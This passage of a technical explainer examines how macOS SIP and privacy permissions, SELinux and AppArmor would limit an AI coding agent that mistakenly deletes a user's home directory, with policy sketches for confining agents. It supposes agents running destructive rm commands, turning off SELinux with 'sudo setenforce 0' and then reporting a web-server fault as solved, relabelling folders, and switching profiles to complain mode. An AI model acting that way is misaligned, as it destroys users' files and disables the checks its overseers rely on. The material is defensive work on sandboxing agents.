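The command that Willison quoted from the December 2025 accident targeted only items in the project and the home directory, none of which were system files. On Anna's Mac, her thesis, photographs and keychain would have no restricted flag, so SIP would not block their deletion, and the permission bits would allow it.

A few empty folders would probably remain. Deleting `/Users/anna` itself requires write permission on `/Users`, which belongs to root. macOS also attaches a rule to standard folders such as Documents that forbids deleting them. Both are discretionary controls, and neither protects the files inside the folders.

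The Mac would still start normally, and Anna could probably log in, because her account record is not in her home directory. She would find an empty desktop and applications that had lost their settings. An agent can cause this damage without an administrator password, so refusing it `sudo` would make no difference.

### Turning SIP off

SIP would offer little protection against root if root could disable it. In 2015, Apple stored the SIP setting in NVRAM, memory that keeps settings while the Mac is off. Root can normally write to NVRAM, so Apple allowed this setting to be changed only from the recovery system, a separate system for repairs.

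Apple silicon Macs add a physical step to turning off SIP. The user must shut down the Mac, start it again by holding the power button, open Terminal in the recovery system, run `csrutil disable` and authenticate. Apple says it requires the button press because malware cannot perform it. The user must also accept Permissive Security, the least strict of the three start-up policies. A company that manages its employees' Macs can also set a password for the recovery system.

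An agent cannot turn SIP off through an ordinary mistake. If it runs `csrutil disable` during normal use, perhaps because an old web page recommends this for an installation problem, the command fails. Turning SIP off requires restarting the Mac, which ends the agent's session, and holding down the power button, which the agent cannot do. The agent can still advise the user to turn SIP off, and the user might follow the advice. The Eclectic Light Company reports that more than one user has disabled SIP for a single task and forgotten to enable it again.

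SIP is on by default, but Apple shipped many new MacBook Pros in late 2016 with it off. Running `csrutil status` during normal use shows the current setting.

### What SIP is worth to the owner of the files

SIP makes a difference only when an agent has administrator rights. Otherwise, file permissions already block changes to nearly all system files, as they did in Mike Wolak's accident on Linux. When an agent with administrator rights tries to delete or change system files by mistake, SIP and the sealed volume can block the attempt, so that the commands produce error messages and the operating system keeps working.

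That saves Anna some trouble, but she could have downloaded macOS again from Apple. If her thesis existed only in her home directory, reinstalling macOS would not recover it. Most of the damage in the survey by Zhong and colleagues was in projects and personal folders, where SIP allows every change.

Anna cannot add her thesis to the protected files either. The Eclectic Light Company tried to copy the `com.apple.rootless` attribute onto an unprotected file on the startup volume, and macOS blocked it. Even if she could protect the thesis this way, her word processor would need an entitlement from Apple to save changes to it.

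## macOS privacy permissions for personal files

System Integrity Protection on macOS does not protect Anna's thesis, but a second system, Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), covers some of her personal data. Under TCC, apps need her consent to access certain folders, databases and devices. TCC falls between discretionary and mandatory control because Anna decides which apps get access, much as she sets her own permission bits, but a program running under her user ID cannot make that decision for her.

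### Which data needs consent

TCC took its current form in macOS 10.14 Mojave in 2018, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025). Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* lists the locations TCC covers: Desktop, Documents, Downloads, iCloud Drive, and anything on a removable or network volume. Photos, contacts, calendars and reminders have separate permissions. TCC also protects the data that Mail, Messages and Safari keep in the home directory's Library folder.

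macOS prompts the user the first time an app tries to read Documents. For Mail or Messages, according to Fileside (2024), the maker of a file manager, the app gets an error with no prompt unless the user has already given it a much broader permission called Full Disk Access.

The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) explains that Apple chose these locations and that users cannot add or remove any. The company's tests on macOS 26.4, reported in *Privacy: Which folders are protected in Tahoe?* (2026), found no special protection for the other standard folders in the home directory, apart from separate controls on the Photos library and some apps' databases. A project in `~/Projects` therefore has no special protection, nor do pictures stored in the Pictures folder outside the Photos library.

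macOS 27 added the data folders of a few selected apps. The security researcher Wojciech Reguła noticed this when Terminal refused to list Firefox's folder but still listed that of MacPass, a password manager. Reguła (2026), in *Crossing the Golden Gate*, traced the difference to a list of apps built into macOS, which Apple can update.

### From a request to a prompt

Every process on a Mac runs under a set of kernel rules called the Platform Sandbox Policy, which also enforces part of SIP. *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024) describes how it works with TCC. The policy sorts files and folders into storage classes, of which macOS 15.1 had about 130. The class for Downloads, for example, covers the Downloads folder in any user's home directory. For some classes, the policy permits an operation only with the user's approval. Suppose `rm` tries to list the contents of Documents:

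1. The kernel looks up the folder's storage class and finds a rule that requires approval.
2. While `rm` waits, the kernel sends a request to `sandboxd`, a helper program outside the kernel, which passes it to `tccd`, the program that manages TCC.
3. `tccd` works out which app is responsible for `rm` and looks for an earlier decision about that app. If it finds none, Anna sees a dialog with the app's name and can allow or refuse access.
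4. The answer goes back to the kernel, which either lists the folder or returns "Operation not permitted".

macOS skips the dialog when Anna has shown what she wants in some other way, for example by choosing a file in an Open window or dragging it onto an app. The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) calls this intent, as opposed to consent. Tsai, in *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access*, cites Howard Oakley's finding that such access lasts until the user resets all permissions and restarts the Mac. If Anna once opened a folder inside Documents from her editor's File menu, the editor may still have access to it, even though the privacy settings show none.

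### Where macOS keeps the decisions

macOS records Anna's answers in a database for her account, and a second database holds decisions for the whole Mac. Before macOS 27, her database was in her home directory, and a program with Full Disk Access could alter it. Apple has now moved it to a protected folder under `/private/var`. In the thread *User TCC DB inaccessible for CI setups*, a developer who used to fill in the database in advance, so that automated tests could run without prompts, reports that direct changes now seem impossible. Commenters on Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* say that both databases become writable if the user turns SIP off.

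An agent on macOS 27 therefore can't give itself access by editing the wrong file, and deleting the home directory no longer deletes the database. An agent trying to fix a permission problem could still run `tccutil reset All`, which clears stored decisions. Anna would lose no files, but she would have to grant her apps' permissions again.

### The responsible app

Command-line programs such as `rm` have no windows in which to ask for consent, so macOS traces each process back to an app that has one. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy: protected folders* (2026) calls the links between them the attribution chain. Suppose Anna starts an agent in Apple's Terminal app. Terminal starts a shell, the shell starts the harness, the harness starts another shell to run the model's command, and that shell starts `rm`. The chain leads from `rm` back to Terminal, so `tccd` applies Terminal's permissions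 to `rm`.

*The Curious Case of the Responsible Process*, from Qt, which makes tools for building apps, describes a test app that requested access to the calendar. The permission dialog named the test app when someone opened it from the Finder, but named iTerm, a terminal program, as the app requesting access when someone started the test app from iTerm's command line.

An agent running in a code editor's built-in terminal normally uses the editor's permissions, and an agent with its own desktop app should use that app's. But an undocumented system function can make a new process responsible for itself, according to advice Tsai quotes in *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process*. Inheritance can also fail. In *TCC Permission Inheritance Failure*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer describes a helper program that did not receive the screen-recording and keyboard permissions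 users had given its parent app.

The agent usually has whatever permissions Anna gave Terminal, perhaps years earlier and for a different reason. TCC cannot distinguish the model's commands from the ones she types. In a post that Tsai quotes, Quinn, who answers developers' questions for Apple, described a similar problem with scripts. The system identifies only the interpreter, the program that runs a script, so permission for one script to use the desktop would let every other script use it too.

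Because macOS attributes an agent's file access to the terminal app it runs in, Anna can use a second terminal app for agents, deny that app access to her folders, and leave her usual terminal's permissions unchanged.

### Full Disk Access and data vaults

Full Disk Access covers all the protected folders, along with mail, messages and browsing data, for which macOS shows no permission prompt. The user has to turn it on for an app in System Settings. Apple intended it for programs such as backup tools, but many people also give it to Terminal to avoid interruptions. The Eclectic Light Company warns that every tool run from Terminal, including a faulty one, then has the same access, and advises removing that access as soon as it is no longer needed.

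This permission removes only TCC's restrictions. The file permission bits still apply, so an agent running as Anna can't delete another user's private files. SIP also still protects the system.

Data vaults are stricter. Only certain programs signed by Apple can open these folders, which Apple builds on the same mandatory access control technology as SIP. The Eclectic Light Company's *No Entry* found examples in Mojave holding previews of documents and what appeared to be transcripts of speech to Siri. Neither Anna nor an app with Full Disk Access can look inside a data vault, so, like SIP's protected folders, data vaults are no use for storing her thesis.

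### Home deletion in three settings

`rm -rf` has to list a folder's contents before it can delete them. If TCC blocks the listing, `rm` cannot get the names of the files inside, and it cannot remove the folder because the folder is not empty. The restriction on reading therefore also prevents this deletion, though Apple may not have intended that.

The table shows how these rules apply to deleting the home folder from a terminal. In the first column of results, Anna has granted nothing and refuses every prompt. In the second, she has allowed access to Desktop, Documents and Downloads only. The entries are inferred from how TCC works, not observed in a test deletion.

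| Files in the home directory | No grants | Folder grants | Full Disk Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, Documents, Downloads | Survive | Deleted | Deleted |
| iCloud Drive | Survives | Survives | Deleted |
| Mail, Messages and Safari data | Survive | Survive | Deleted |
| Photos library | Survives | Survives | Probably deleted |
| Firefox's data, on macOS 27 | Survives | Survives | Probably deleted |
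| Data vaults | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Projects elsewhere, loose pictures, most hidden settings files | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |

If Anna hasn't granted Terminal access to any protected folders, she keeps her thesis if it is in Documents but loses the code in `~/Projects`. The prompts may also alert her to the mistake. If Terminal requests access to her desktop while an agent is supposed to be tidying a code repository, she can refuse and stop the command. By then `rm` may already have emptied some unprotected folders, since it doesn't necessarily start with the protected ones. She might also click Allow, because the dialog names the terminal and the folder but doesn't show the command.

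Folder grants remove most of this protection, and anyone who works on documents from a terminal will eventually see the prompt for one and accept it. If the December 2025 accident did empty the developer's Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, the terminal probably had folder grants or Full Disk Access by then.

Adding `sudo` changes little for these folders, because the kernel policy also applies to root and macOS still treats Terminal as the responsible app. If a command run from a terminal with no privacy permissions tried to delete the whole disk, every account's Documents folder should survive, but applications and other personal files would not. Apps also need consent to access removable and network disks. In The Eclectic Light Company's tests, however, macOS did not protect a spare volume on a backup drive that connected automatically at startup, though the Time Machine backups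 were read-only.

### Reading, writing and deleting

TCC is designed to stop apps from taking private data, which limits its value against accidents. The Eclectic Light Company tested it with an app called Insent, which tried to write a text file to each protected location and list what was there. In Desktop, Documents and Downloads, listing the folder required consent but writing a file did not. On removable and network volumes, both actions required consent, and consent to one also covered the other.

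The tests did not include deletion. Deleting a file whose name the agent already knows doesn't require listing the folder's contents, and the kernel treats it as a change to the folder, so `rm ~/Documents/thesis.docx` would probably work without consent. Overwriting the file probably would too. The protection in the "no grants" column should therefore stop a recursive deletion that starts in a folder above the file, which is how the worst accidents happened, but an agent that knows the file's exact path could still destroy it.

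Once Anna has given an app access to a folder, macOS stores the decision and does not ask again, whereas the approval prompts in many harnesses appear for each action. macOS doesn't ask again after a refusal either, so she has to change her answer in System Settings. But Tsai reports repeated prompts for apps that already had access, and The Eclectic Light Company could find no setting that withdraws consent for iCloud Drive.

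TCC also has no read-only permission, so Anna cannot use it to let an agent summarise her documents without also letting it change them. In *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, Tsai (2026) asks Apple to add such an option, arguing that users would share data more readily if they knew an app could not "mess it up".

### Changes for agents in 2026

In October 2026 Apple told developers that it would tighten Full Disk Access, and gave AI agents as a reason. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, reproduces the statement and links it to a journalist's claim that Meta's agent Muse had read and uploaded private messages. Apple's concern was again exposure, since the statement mentions files, mail, messages and browsing history that apps could reveal, but not files that they could delete.

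macOS 27.3, which was still in beta in early December, changes how users grant Full Disk Access. When a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button is now "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the protected folders the user selects. To grant everything, the user has to choose "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of data separately, and enter their password. Developers of backup software can apply for an exemption from the new procedure. Apps still cannot declare to macOS which folders they need, so an agent's developer has to explain this to users.

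The third beta added warnings about what a grant exposes. Before an app gets access to the Mail folder, the dialog shows how many emails the folder contains and the date of the oldest. It also warns that the app will be able to read, delete, change and export everything in the folder, according to *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app* (Neto, 2026). Apple is also splitting up the permission to control other apps, so that Anna could let an agent operate Mail but not Messages, according to *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026).

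An earlier change probably doesn't help with agents. Since macOS 26.4, Terminal has warned users who paste certain harmful commands, according to MacRumors' *macOS 26.4 Introduces New Security Feature for Terminal Commands* (2026). A harness passes its commands straight to a shell without pasting them, so it should not trigger the warning.

If an agent tries to delete Anna's home folder, the main benefit of macOS 27.3 is that she can give a terminal access to one protected folder without giving it access to all the others. The folders she selects are as exposed as before, and her projects outside the protected locations gain no protection. The update also leaves existing permissions in effect, so a terminal with Full Disk Access keeps it unless she turns it off.

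## SELinux: labels, confined services and unconfined users

On Linux, the computer's administrator can decide what SELinux covers, whereas Apple decides which files System Integrity Protection (SIP) covers on a Mac. The US National Security Agency released SELinux in December 2000, and the main Linux kernel has included it since 2003. Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux enforce it by default, and so does SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 16.0, according to SUSE's *SLES SELinux*. SELinux rules could protect Anna's thesis from an agent, but the policy that comes with Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux has no such rules.

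### Labels

SELinux gives every process and every file a label, called a security context. The command `ls -Z` shows the labels of files. For a document in Anna's home directory on Fedora, it would typically show:

`unconfined_u:object_r:user_home_t:s0`

| Field | Value here | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| User | `unconfined_u` | Names an identity in the policy, which is separate from the Linux user ID |
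| Role | `object_r` | Limits the types that a person's processes can have; on files it is only a placeholder |
| Type | `user_home_t` | Determines most access decisions |
| Level | `s0` | Gives a sensitivity, sometimes followed by categories |

Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux* explains that most rules use only the type. SELinux's documentation also calls a process's type its domain. The level is a remnant of military secrecy rules. Ančincová, Gkioka and Čapek write in *SELinux User's and Administrator's Guide* that the default policy has a single sensitivity, `s0`, and 1,024 categories. A separate policy enforces the Bell–LaPadula model, but the version Red Hat shipped with that guide did not support a graphical desktop.

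A new file normally takes the type of the directory that contains it, but the home directory is an exception. CentOS's *TE Rules* gives its type as `user_home_dir_t`, and a rule assigns `user_home_t` to files that a program creates there. Anything created in its subfolders inherits `user_home_t`, so Anna's thesis, photographs and source code usually all have the same type.

Linux stores a file's SELinux label with the file as an extended attribute, so the label stays the same even if the file has several path names. AppArmor rules identify files by path instead.

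### Reading an allow rule

SELinux's main mechanism is type enforcement, which forbids every access that no rule explicitly allows. *Concepts* (2006), a chapter of the textbook *SELinux by Example*, introduces it with this rule:

`allow user_t bin_t : file { read execute getattr };`

`allow` grants access. `user_t` is the source type, which is the type of the process making the request, such as an ordinary user's shell. `bin_t` is the target type, which is the type of the object, here a program file. `file` is the object class, which covers ordinary files but not directories or network connections. The braces contain the permissions to read the file, run it, and view attributes such as its date. Any `user_t` process can therefore do these three things to any ordinary file of type `bin_t`. It can't write to such files unless another rule allows it, even when it runs as root.

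If $A$ is the set of everything the allow rules grant, type enforcement permits an operation $op$ by a subject $S$ on an object $O$ when

$$(\text{type}(S),\ \text{type}(O),\ \text{class}(O),\ op) \in A$$

This condition doesn't include the file's name, owner or contents. The policy always treats two ordinary files of the same type the same way, so it cannot protect Anna's thesis from a program that is allowed to delete her old shopping lists unless the thesis and the lists have different types.

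SELinux's permissions are also finer than the three Unix bits. Gentoo Wiki's *SELinux/Type enforcement* lists `unlink`, the permission to delete a file, separately from `write` and `rename`. SELinux checks `unlink` on the file itself as well as the process's permissions on the directory, so a policy could let a program edit the thesis but not delete it. This would help only a little, because a program that can write to a file can also erase its contents.

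A complete policy is very long. Ančincová and colleagues counted 262,796 allow rules and 3,001 types in one version of the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 policy.

### How a process gets its type

A new process starts with its parent's type, but the type can change when it runs a different program. `passwd`, the program that changes a user's password, has to write to `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps passwords in scrambled form. The program file has the type `passwd_exec_t`. When Anna's shell starts it, the process's type changes to `passwd_t`, which is allowed to write to `/etc/shadow`. No rule lets a mail server write to `/etc/shadow`, even if the server runs as root.

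The policy must grant three permissions for this change, according to *Concepts*:

1. The old type may execute files of type `passwd_exec_t`.
2. The new type accepts `passwd_exec_t` as an entry point, so a process cannot enter `passwd_t` by running some other program.
3. The old type may change to the new one.

The process's role must also allow the new type. A separate `type_transition` rule makes the kernel attempt the change automatically, so Anna doesn't have to request it.

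A process keeps its parent's type unless a rule specifies a change. An agent's harness normally has the same type as the shell that started it, as do the shell that runs the model's command and the `rm` process that deletes the files.

### A web server and a file in a home directory

Suppose Anna writes a web page, saves it as `/home/anna/site/index.html`, and sets the permission bits on the file and its folders so that everyone can read them. She then configures the Apache web server to publish the page. When a visitor requests it:

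1. Apache asks the kernel to open the file. Its process has its own user ID and the type `httpd_t`.
2. The kernel checks the permission bits. Apache isn't the owner, but the bits for everyone else allow reading, so this check succeeds.
3. SELinux looks for a rule that lets `httpd_t` read a file of type `user_home_t`. The default policy has no active rule of this kind, so SELinux refuses. It may already have refused at the home directory, which has a type of its own.
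4. The kernel returns "Permission denied", and the visitor sees the error "403 Forbidden".

If the permission bits had blocked the request, SELinux would not have logged a refusal.

Ančincová and colleagues demonstrate the effect of the process type with an experiment. They put a test file in Apache's own folder, and Apache served it. They then changed the file's type to `samba_share_t`, the type for files that the Samba service shares over a network. The permission bits still allowed access, but Apache returned 403. The system log recorded `httpd_t` as the source type, `samba_share_t` as the target type, and `getattr` as the refused permission.

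In the second half of the experiment, the label on Apache's program file was changed so that the server ran as `unconfined_service_t` instead of `httpd_t`. It then served the same file without an error. The served file's label and permission bits were the same as in the failed request, so the different process type explains the result.

Publishing pages from home directories is common enough that the SELinux policy includes a switch for it. An administrator can turn on such switches, called booleans, without writing new rules.

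### The targeted policy

Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux use the targeted policy, which confines particular programs, mainly services that accept network connections, and leaves most other activity unconfined. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, Ančincová and colleagues counted about 550 process types, about 50 of them unconfined.

Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 maps all Linux users, including those with administrative privileges, to `unconfined_u` by default, according to Red Hat's *Managing confined and unconfined users*. Their shells have the type `unconfined_t`. SELinux still checks these processes, but its policy allows them almost everything, so in practice only the ordinary permission bits limit what they can do to files.

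The exemption spares people refusals in work that no policy writer could predict. But it also covers an agent that Anna starts from a terminal, which inherits `unconfined_t` along with her user ID. If the agent runs `id -Z`, it will normally see:

`unconfined_u:unconfined_r:unconfined_t:s0-s0:c0.c1023`

The final part of the label gives the agent access to every category. If the agent uses `sudo`, its user ID changes to root's, but on a default system its type remains `unconfined_t`.

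Some programs, such as `passwd`, move into a confined type when started from an unconfined shell, but others do so only when a system service starts them. daal-cloud's *Running rsync from a systemd timer on Bazzite (SELinux rsync_t domain)* describes a backup on a Fedora-based system that ran the copying program `rsync` as root. When the system's scheduler started `rsync`, it moved into the confined type `rsync_t` and behaved differently than it did in a `sudo` shell. An agent could therefore test a backup command successfully in Anna's terminal, schedule it to run overnight, and leave her with a backup that fails.

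### Home and whole-disk deletion under the default policy

Suppose an agent on Fedora runs `rm -rf` on Anna's home directory. The `rm` process has the type `unconfined_t`, and her files have the type `user_home_t`. The policy allows an unconfined process to delete these files, so the result is the same as without SELinux.

If an unconfined agent runs `sudo rm -rf /*`, SELinux still allows it to delete nearly everything, including system programs, settings, all users' home directories and the files that store the SELinux policy. The computer probably won't start again.

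The same mistake would not destroy a Mac's operating system, because SIP and the sealed system volume restrict root. SELinux can also restrict root, but the targeted policy exempts administrators' shells.

### Confined users

An administrator can map a person to a confined SELinux user instead. The new mapping applies from the next login, and the SELinux user cannot change during a session. The two most relevant choices for an agent are `user_u`, which allows ordinary work but neither `su` nor `sudo`, and `staff_u`, which allows `sudo`. The stricter `guest_u` has no network access, so an agent could not reach a model on the internet.

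Neither `user_u` nor `staff_u` prevents an agent from deleting files in Anna's home directory, because both let her programs create, change and delete her documents. The policy has a boolean that stops some confined users from running programs stored in their home directories. It would not stop `rm`, which is a system program, and it could prevent an agent from testing code it had just built.

Confined users do help against whole-disk deletion. Under `user_u`, `sudo` fails, so the command never runs as root. If the agent then tried again without `sudo`, the permission bits would protect the system files, as they did in Mike Wolak's accident, but Anna would lose her home directory.

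Under `staff_u`, what a command run through `sudo` can do depends on the role that `sudo` gives it. Red Hat's standard setup switches to `sysadm_r`, a role for general administration, in which an agent can do about as much damage as an unconfined administrator. Ančincová and colleagues show how to switch to `webadm_r` instead. A command in that role runs as root, but the policy lets it administer only files that belong to the Apache web server. By default, `webadm_r` cannot read or change users' files. `dbadm_r` is a similar role for databases.

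The table gives the expected results, which follow from the rules and not from test deletions.

| SELinux user | Home deletion | Whole-disk deletion |
|---|---|---|
| `unconfined_u` (the default) | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| `user_u` | Succeeds | Fails, because `sudo` is not available |
| `staff_u`, with `sudo` giving `sysadm_r` | Succeeds | Mostly succeeds |
| `staff_u`, with `sudo` giving `webadm_r` | Succeeds | Deletes the web server's files, but home directories and most of the system should survive |

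The last arrangement would suit an agent that maintains a web server, because the role matches the job, although the agent could still delete the website. On a laptop, where most of the valuable files are in one person's home directory, confining that person helps much less.

### A type for agents

To protect Anna's documents from her own agent, the policy has to distinguish the agent from Anna and the project from the rest of her files. It can do this with a new type for the agent's processes and a new type for project files. The core of such a policy might look like this:

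```
type agent_t;
type agent_exec_t;
type agent_project_t;

type_transition unconfined_t agent_exec_t : process agent_t;

allow agent_t agent_project_t : dir
    { getattr open read search write add_name remove_name create rmdir };
allow agent_t agent_project_t : file
    { getattr open read write create rename unlink };

allow agent_t { user_home_dir_t user_home_t } : dir
    { getattr open read search };
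allow agent_t user_home_t : file { getattr open read };
```

`agent_t` is the type of the running agent, `agent_exec_t` labels its program file, and `agent_project_t` labels the project. The `type_transition` line makes the kernel move the agent into `agent_t` when Anna starts it from her shell. The next two rules let the agent create, change and delete things in the project. The last two let it read the rest of her home directory but not change it.

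A working policy would need many more rules, including permissions to change type, use system libraries and connect to the model over the network. Posit's *SELinux Customization*, a guide to adapting the policy for the company's data-science software, shows how to declare a new file label and package it as a module.

Suppose the agent now runs the command from the December 2025 accident, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. `rm` inherits `agent_t`, so it can delete the three project folders, as intended. It can then list the home directory, but no rule lets it `unlink` files of type `user_home_t`, so it fails to delete them and the thesis survives. If the project is inside the home directory, though, `rm` will reach it through `~/` and delete all the files in it. The policy then limits the loss to the project but doesn't prevent it.

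These rules would still apply if the agent became root, as long as it stayed in `agent_t`. The policy's author would have to make sure that `sudo` didn't move it into a more powerful type.

#### Existing policies for agents

Federico Manzella packaged a policy for the coding agent OpenCode on Fedora in May 2026. According to its description in Fedora COPR's *opencode.spec*, the agent may read and write files of type `user_home_t`, the general type for files in a home directory. The description equates this type with the current project directory, but the rule also covers Anna's thesis. The policy forbids writing to the folders that hold SSH and GnuPG keys, which have their own types. If the agent deleted what it could in her home directory, Anna might therefore lose her documents but still have her keys.

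The package also blocks nothing when first installed and only logs what it would have refused. According to the instructions, the user works normally for a session, runs `audit2allow` to turn the logged refusals into new allow rules, and then starts enforcement. This saves writing hundreds of rules by hand, but `audit2allow` cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones. If the agent deletes one unwanted file of a certain type during that session, the new rules may let it delete every file of that type. Anna would have to read the rules before installing them.

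WarGloom's *selinux-agent-confinement* is a set of instructions that an agent can use to write an SELinux policy. The policy limits agents to project directories that the user has labelled and protects the rest of the home directory. One public catalogue listed the instructions with no installations.

#### What a custom type costs

Someone has to label each project. `semanage fcontext` records which type a path should have, and `restorecon` applies it to existing files. `chcon` is quicker and changes labels directly, but the change is lost the next time the system restores its default labels.

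Many development tools also use files outside the project. The sketch lets Git read its settings from the home directory, but it doesn't let package managers save downloads there, as they often do. SSH keys have the type `ssh_home_t`, so Git could not use Anna's key to send her work to a server. Each blocked use needs another rule or label. Zhong and colleagues found that Gemini's harness blocked all access outside the project, which stopped agents from installing software the project needed and led users to turn off its protection entirely.

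Moving a file can leave it with the wrong label, because a moved file keeps its old type, while a copied file normally takes the type of its new folder. If Anna moves her notes from Documents into the project, they remain `user_home_t` and the agent cannot edit them. If she moves a finished report from the project to Documents, it remains `agent_project_t`. The agent could still overwrite the report's contents, but it could not delete the report, because it has no permission to remove entries from Documents. Running `restorecon` on Documents would correct the label.

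The agent's program file also needs the right label. If the harness updates itself by writing a new program file, that file may take the ordinary type of its folder. The `type_transition` rule would then no longer match, and the next session would run as `unconfined_t` without any warning. Anna can check by asking the agent to run `id -Z`.

### Container labels

Type enforcement can work well when software assigns the labels, as it does for containers. A container is a group of processes with its own view of the file system, and many people run agents in one. KubeDojo's *SELinux Contexts* lists the two main types as `container_t` for the processes and `container_file_t` for their files. Each container also gets its own categories. Two containers running under the same type can't change each other's files, because their categories don't match.

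If Anna wants a container to work on a folder from her home directory, she can mount the folder so that it appears inside the container. But her files have the type `user_home_t`, and processes of type `container_t` may not change them. Docker and Podman therefore have an option to relabel a folder as they mount it. Adding `:z` to the mount gives the contents a label that all containers can use, and `:Z` gives them a label for that container alone.

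Relabelling a project folder is usually what Anna wants. Relabelling her whole home directory replaces the type of every file in it, including those that confined services rely on. For example, the list of keys allowed to log in over SSH normally has the type `ssh_home_t`. If that file becomes `container_file_t`, SELinux can stop the SSH server from reading it, and Anna can then no longer log in remotely with her key. Relabelling a system directory such as `/usr` or `/etc` is worse, because services may fail the next time the computer starts.

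An agent could make this mistake while trying to help. If its container reports "Permission denied" on a mounted folder, adding `:Z` is the standard fix, and it works. The command deletes nothing, and an unconfined desktop session can still open the files, so the damage may go unnoticed until someone tries to log in from another machine. `restorecon -R -F` restores the default labels, but any labels Anna set only with `chcon` are lost.

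Relabelling also gives the container permission to delete whatever is in the folder. The udica tool can write a narrower policy for a particular container, based on its mounts and network ports, according to skills.sh's *selinux knowledge patch*. Udica can also generate a custom confined user, according to documentation in an AlmaLinux code repository, and the documented steps include relabelling that user's home directory.

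### Permissive mode and switching SELinux off

SELinux has three modes. In enforcing mode, it blocks whatever the policy doesn't allow. In permissive mode, it logs the operations it would have blocked but lets them go ahead, which is useful for testing a new policy. Disabled mode turns SELinux off. New files then get no labels, so an administrator who wants to turn it back on has to relabel the disk.

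Root can switch SELinux from enforcing to permissive mode by running `setenforce 0`. The change takes effect immediately and lasts until the next restart, unless someone also edits the configuration file. An agent that can use `sudo` on a default Fedora system can therefore turn off enforcement by itself, which it could not do with SIP.

People often run `setenforce 0` to get past an error. grokdatum's *SELinux & Linux Hardening Footguns* describes the usual sequence, in which a service fails to start, the log shows a refusal, the administrator runs the command, and the service works. Some vendors encourage the habit. open-appsec's *SELinux*, a help page for a security product, explains how to disable SELinux temporarily or permanently.

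An agent could easily do the same. Suppose Anna asks one to find out why her web page returns 403. It changes the permission bits, which has no effect because they were already correct. It then runs `sudo setenforce 0`, the page loads, and the agent tells her the problem is solved. It would be better to put a correctly labeled copy of the page in the web server's folder, or to turn on the boolean for home directories. Either repair would leave the rest of the policy in force.

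No public incident report appears to document an agent switching SELinux off by mistake. Elastic's *Potential Disabling of SELinux*, a rule for security monitoring software, raises an alert when any process runs `setenforce 0`. It matches the command and its argument, so it would raise the alert whether an agent or an intruder ran the command.

Under the targeted policy, permissive mode doesn't make it any easier for an unconfined agent to delete Anna's home directory or the whole disk, because SELinux allows both in enforcing mode too. Anna does lose the confinement of her web server and other services, which protects her against attacks from the network. If she has written a special type for her agent, permissive mode also stops enforcing the rule that kept the agent away from her thesis. An administrator can limit the loss by making only one type permissive. For instance, `semanage permissive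 -a httpd_t` suspends enforcement for the web server and leaves the agent's restrictions in place.

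## AppArmor: profiles for individual programs

Ubuntu and Debian use AppArmor by default instead of SELinux. An AppArmor profile is a set of rules for one program. It lists the paths of the files that the program may use, so the files need no labels.

In *SubDomain*, Cowan, Beattie and colleagues (2000) described the system that later became AppArmor. They designed it for server appliances, whose owners wanted "the maintenance factor of a toaster" and would not keep installing security fixes. At the time, restricting a program usually meant creating a user account for it, which only root could do. SubDomain attached the limits to the program itself, so they applied whoever ran it. The researchers addressed only damage to the system, not leaks of secrets, so their aim was close to what Anna needs from a limit on her agent.

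### Reading a profile

Suppose Anna's project is in `/home/anna/site`, and its `data` folder holds survey responses that nobody should change. A profile for her agent might begin like this:

```
include <tunables/global>

profile agent /usr/local/bin/agent {
  include <abstractions/base>
  include <abstractions/nameservice>
  network,

  /{,**} r,
  owner /home/anna/site/** mrwkix,
  audit deny /home/anna/site/data/{,**} w,
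  owner /tmp/** rw,
  /usr/** mrix,
}
```

The first line loads shared definitions. The `profile` line names the profile and gives the path of the program it applies to, so the kernel attaches the profile when Anna starts that program from her shell. The two `include` lines inside the braces add rules that many programs need, such as those for reading shared libraries and looking up internet names. `network,` permits all network connections.

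Each file rule combines a path pattern with letters for the permitted operations. `r` means read, `w` write, `k` lock, `m` load into memory as executable code, and `ix` run as a program. `*` matches names within one folder, while `**` also reaches into subfolders. The rule `/{,**} r` therefore lets the agent read any file that the permission bits allow. The next rule lets it change and run files in the project, and `owner` limits this to files owned by the process's user ID. The last two rules let the agent write temporary files and run installed programs.

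According to AppArmor's manual page for profiles, a program needs write permission (`w`) on a file to delete it. Unlike an SELinux policy, an AppArmor profile therefore can't let an agent edit a file without also letting it delete the file. The stricter `a` permission only lets a program add to the end of a file, which would suit a log.

The `deny` rule overrides the broader project rule, so the agent can read the survey responses but can't change or delete them. AppArmor normally doesn't log refusals under a `deny` rule, and `audit` turns logging on. The pattern `{,**}` covers both the `data` folder and its contents. If the rule covered only the contents, an agent tidying the project could rename the folder to `old-data`, and the rule would no longer match the files' paths.

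AppArmor blocks anything the profile doesn't list. A real profile would need more rules, for example to let the agent save its settings and use package managers' caches.

Because AppArmor's rules use paths, moving a file can change its protection. If Anna moves a finished report from the project to Documents, the agent can no longer write to it, whereas under SELinux the report would keep its project label. AppArmor also uses the path to match the agent's program to its profile. An update that replaces the program file at the same path keeps the profile, but one that installs the new version in a different folder leaves the agent without it.

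### Enforce and complain modes

A profile in enforce mode blocks whatever its rules don't permit. The program gets an ordinary permission error, and the system log records the profile, the path and the operation. In complain mode, AppArmor logs the same violations but allows most of them, though it normally still enforces explicit `deny` rules.

Administrators build profiles by running the program in complain mode and then using `aa-logprof`, which reads the log and suggests rules to add. This has the same weakness as SELinux's `audit2allow`, because a rule based on a mistaken deletion permits similar deletions later.

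Root can switch one profile to complain mode with `aa-complain`, so an unconfined agent with `sudo` can too. Since Ubuntu 24.04, turning AppArmor off entirely has required setting a kernel start-up option and restarting, according to Ubuntu's *AppArmor*.

### Programs without a profile

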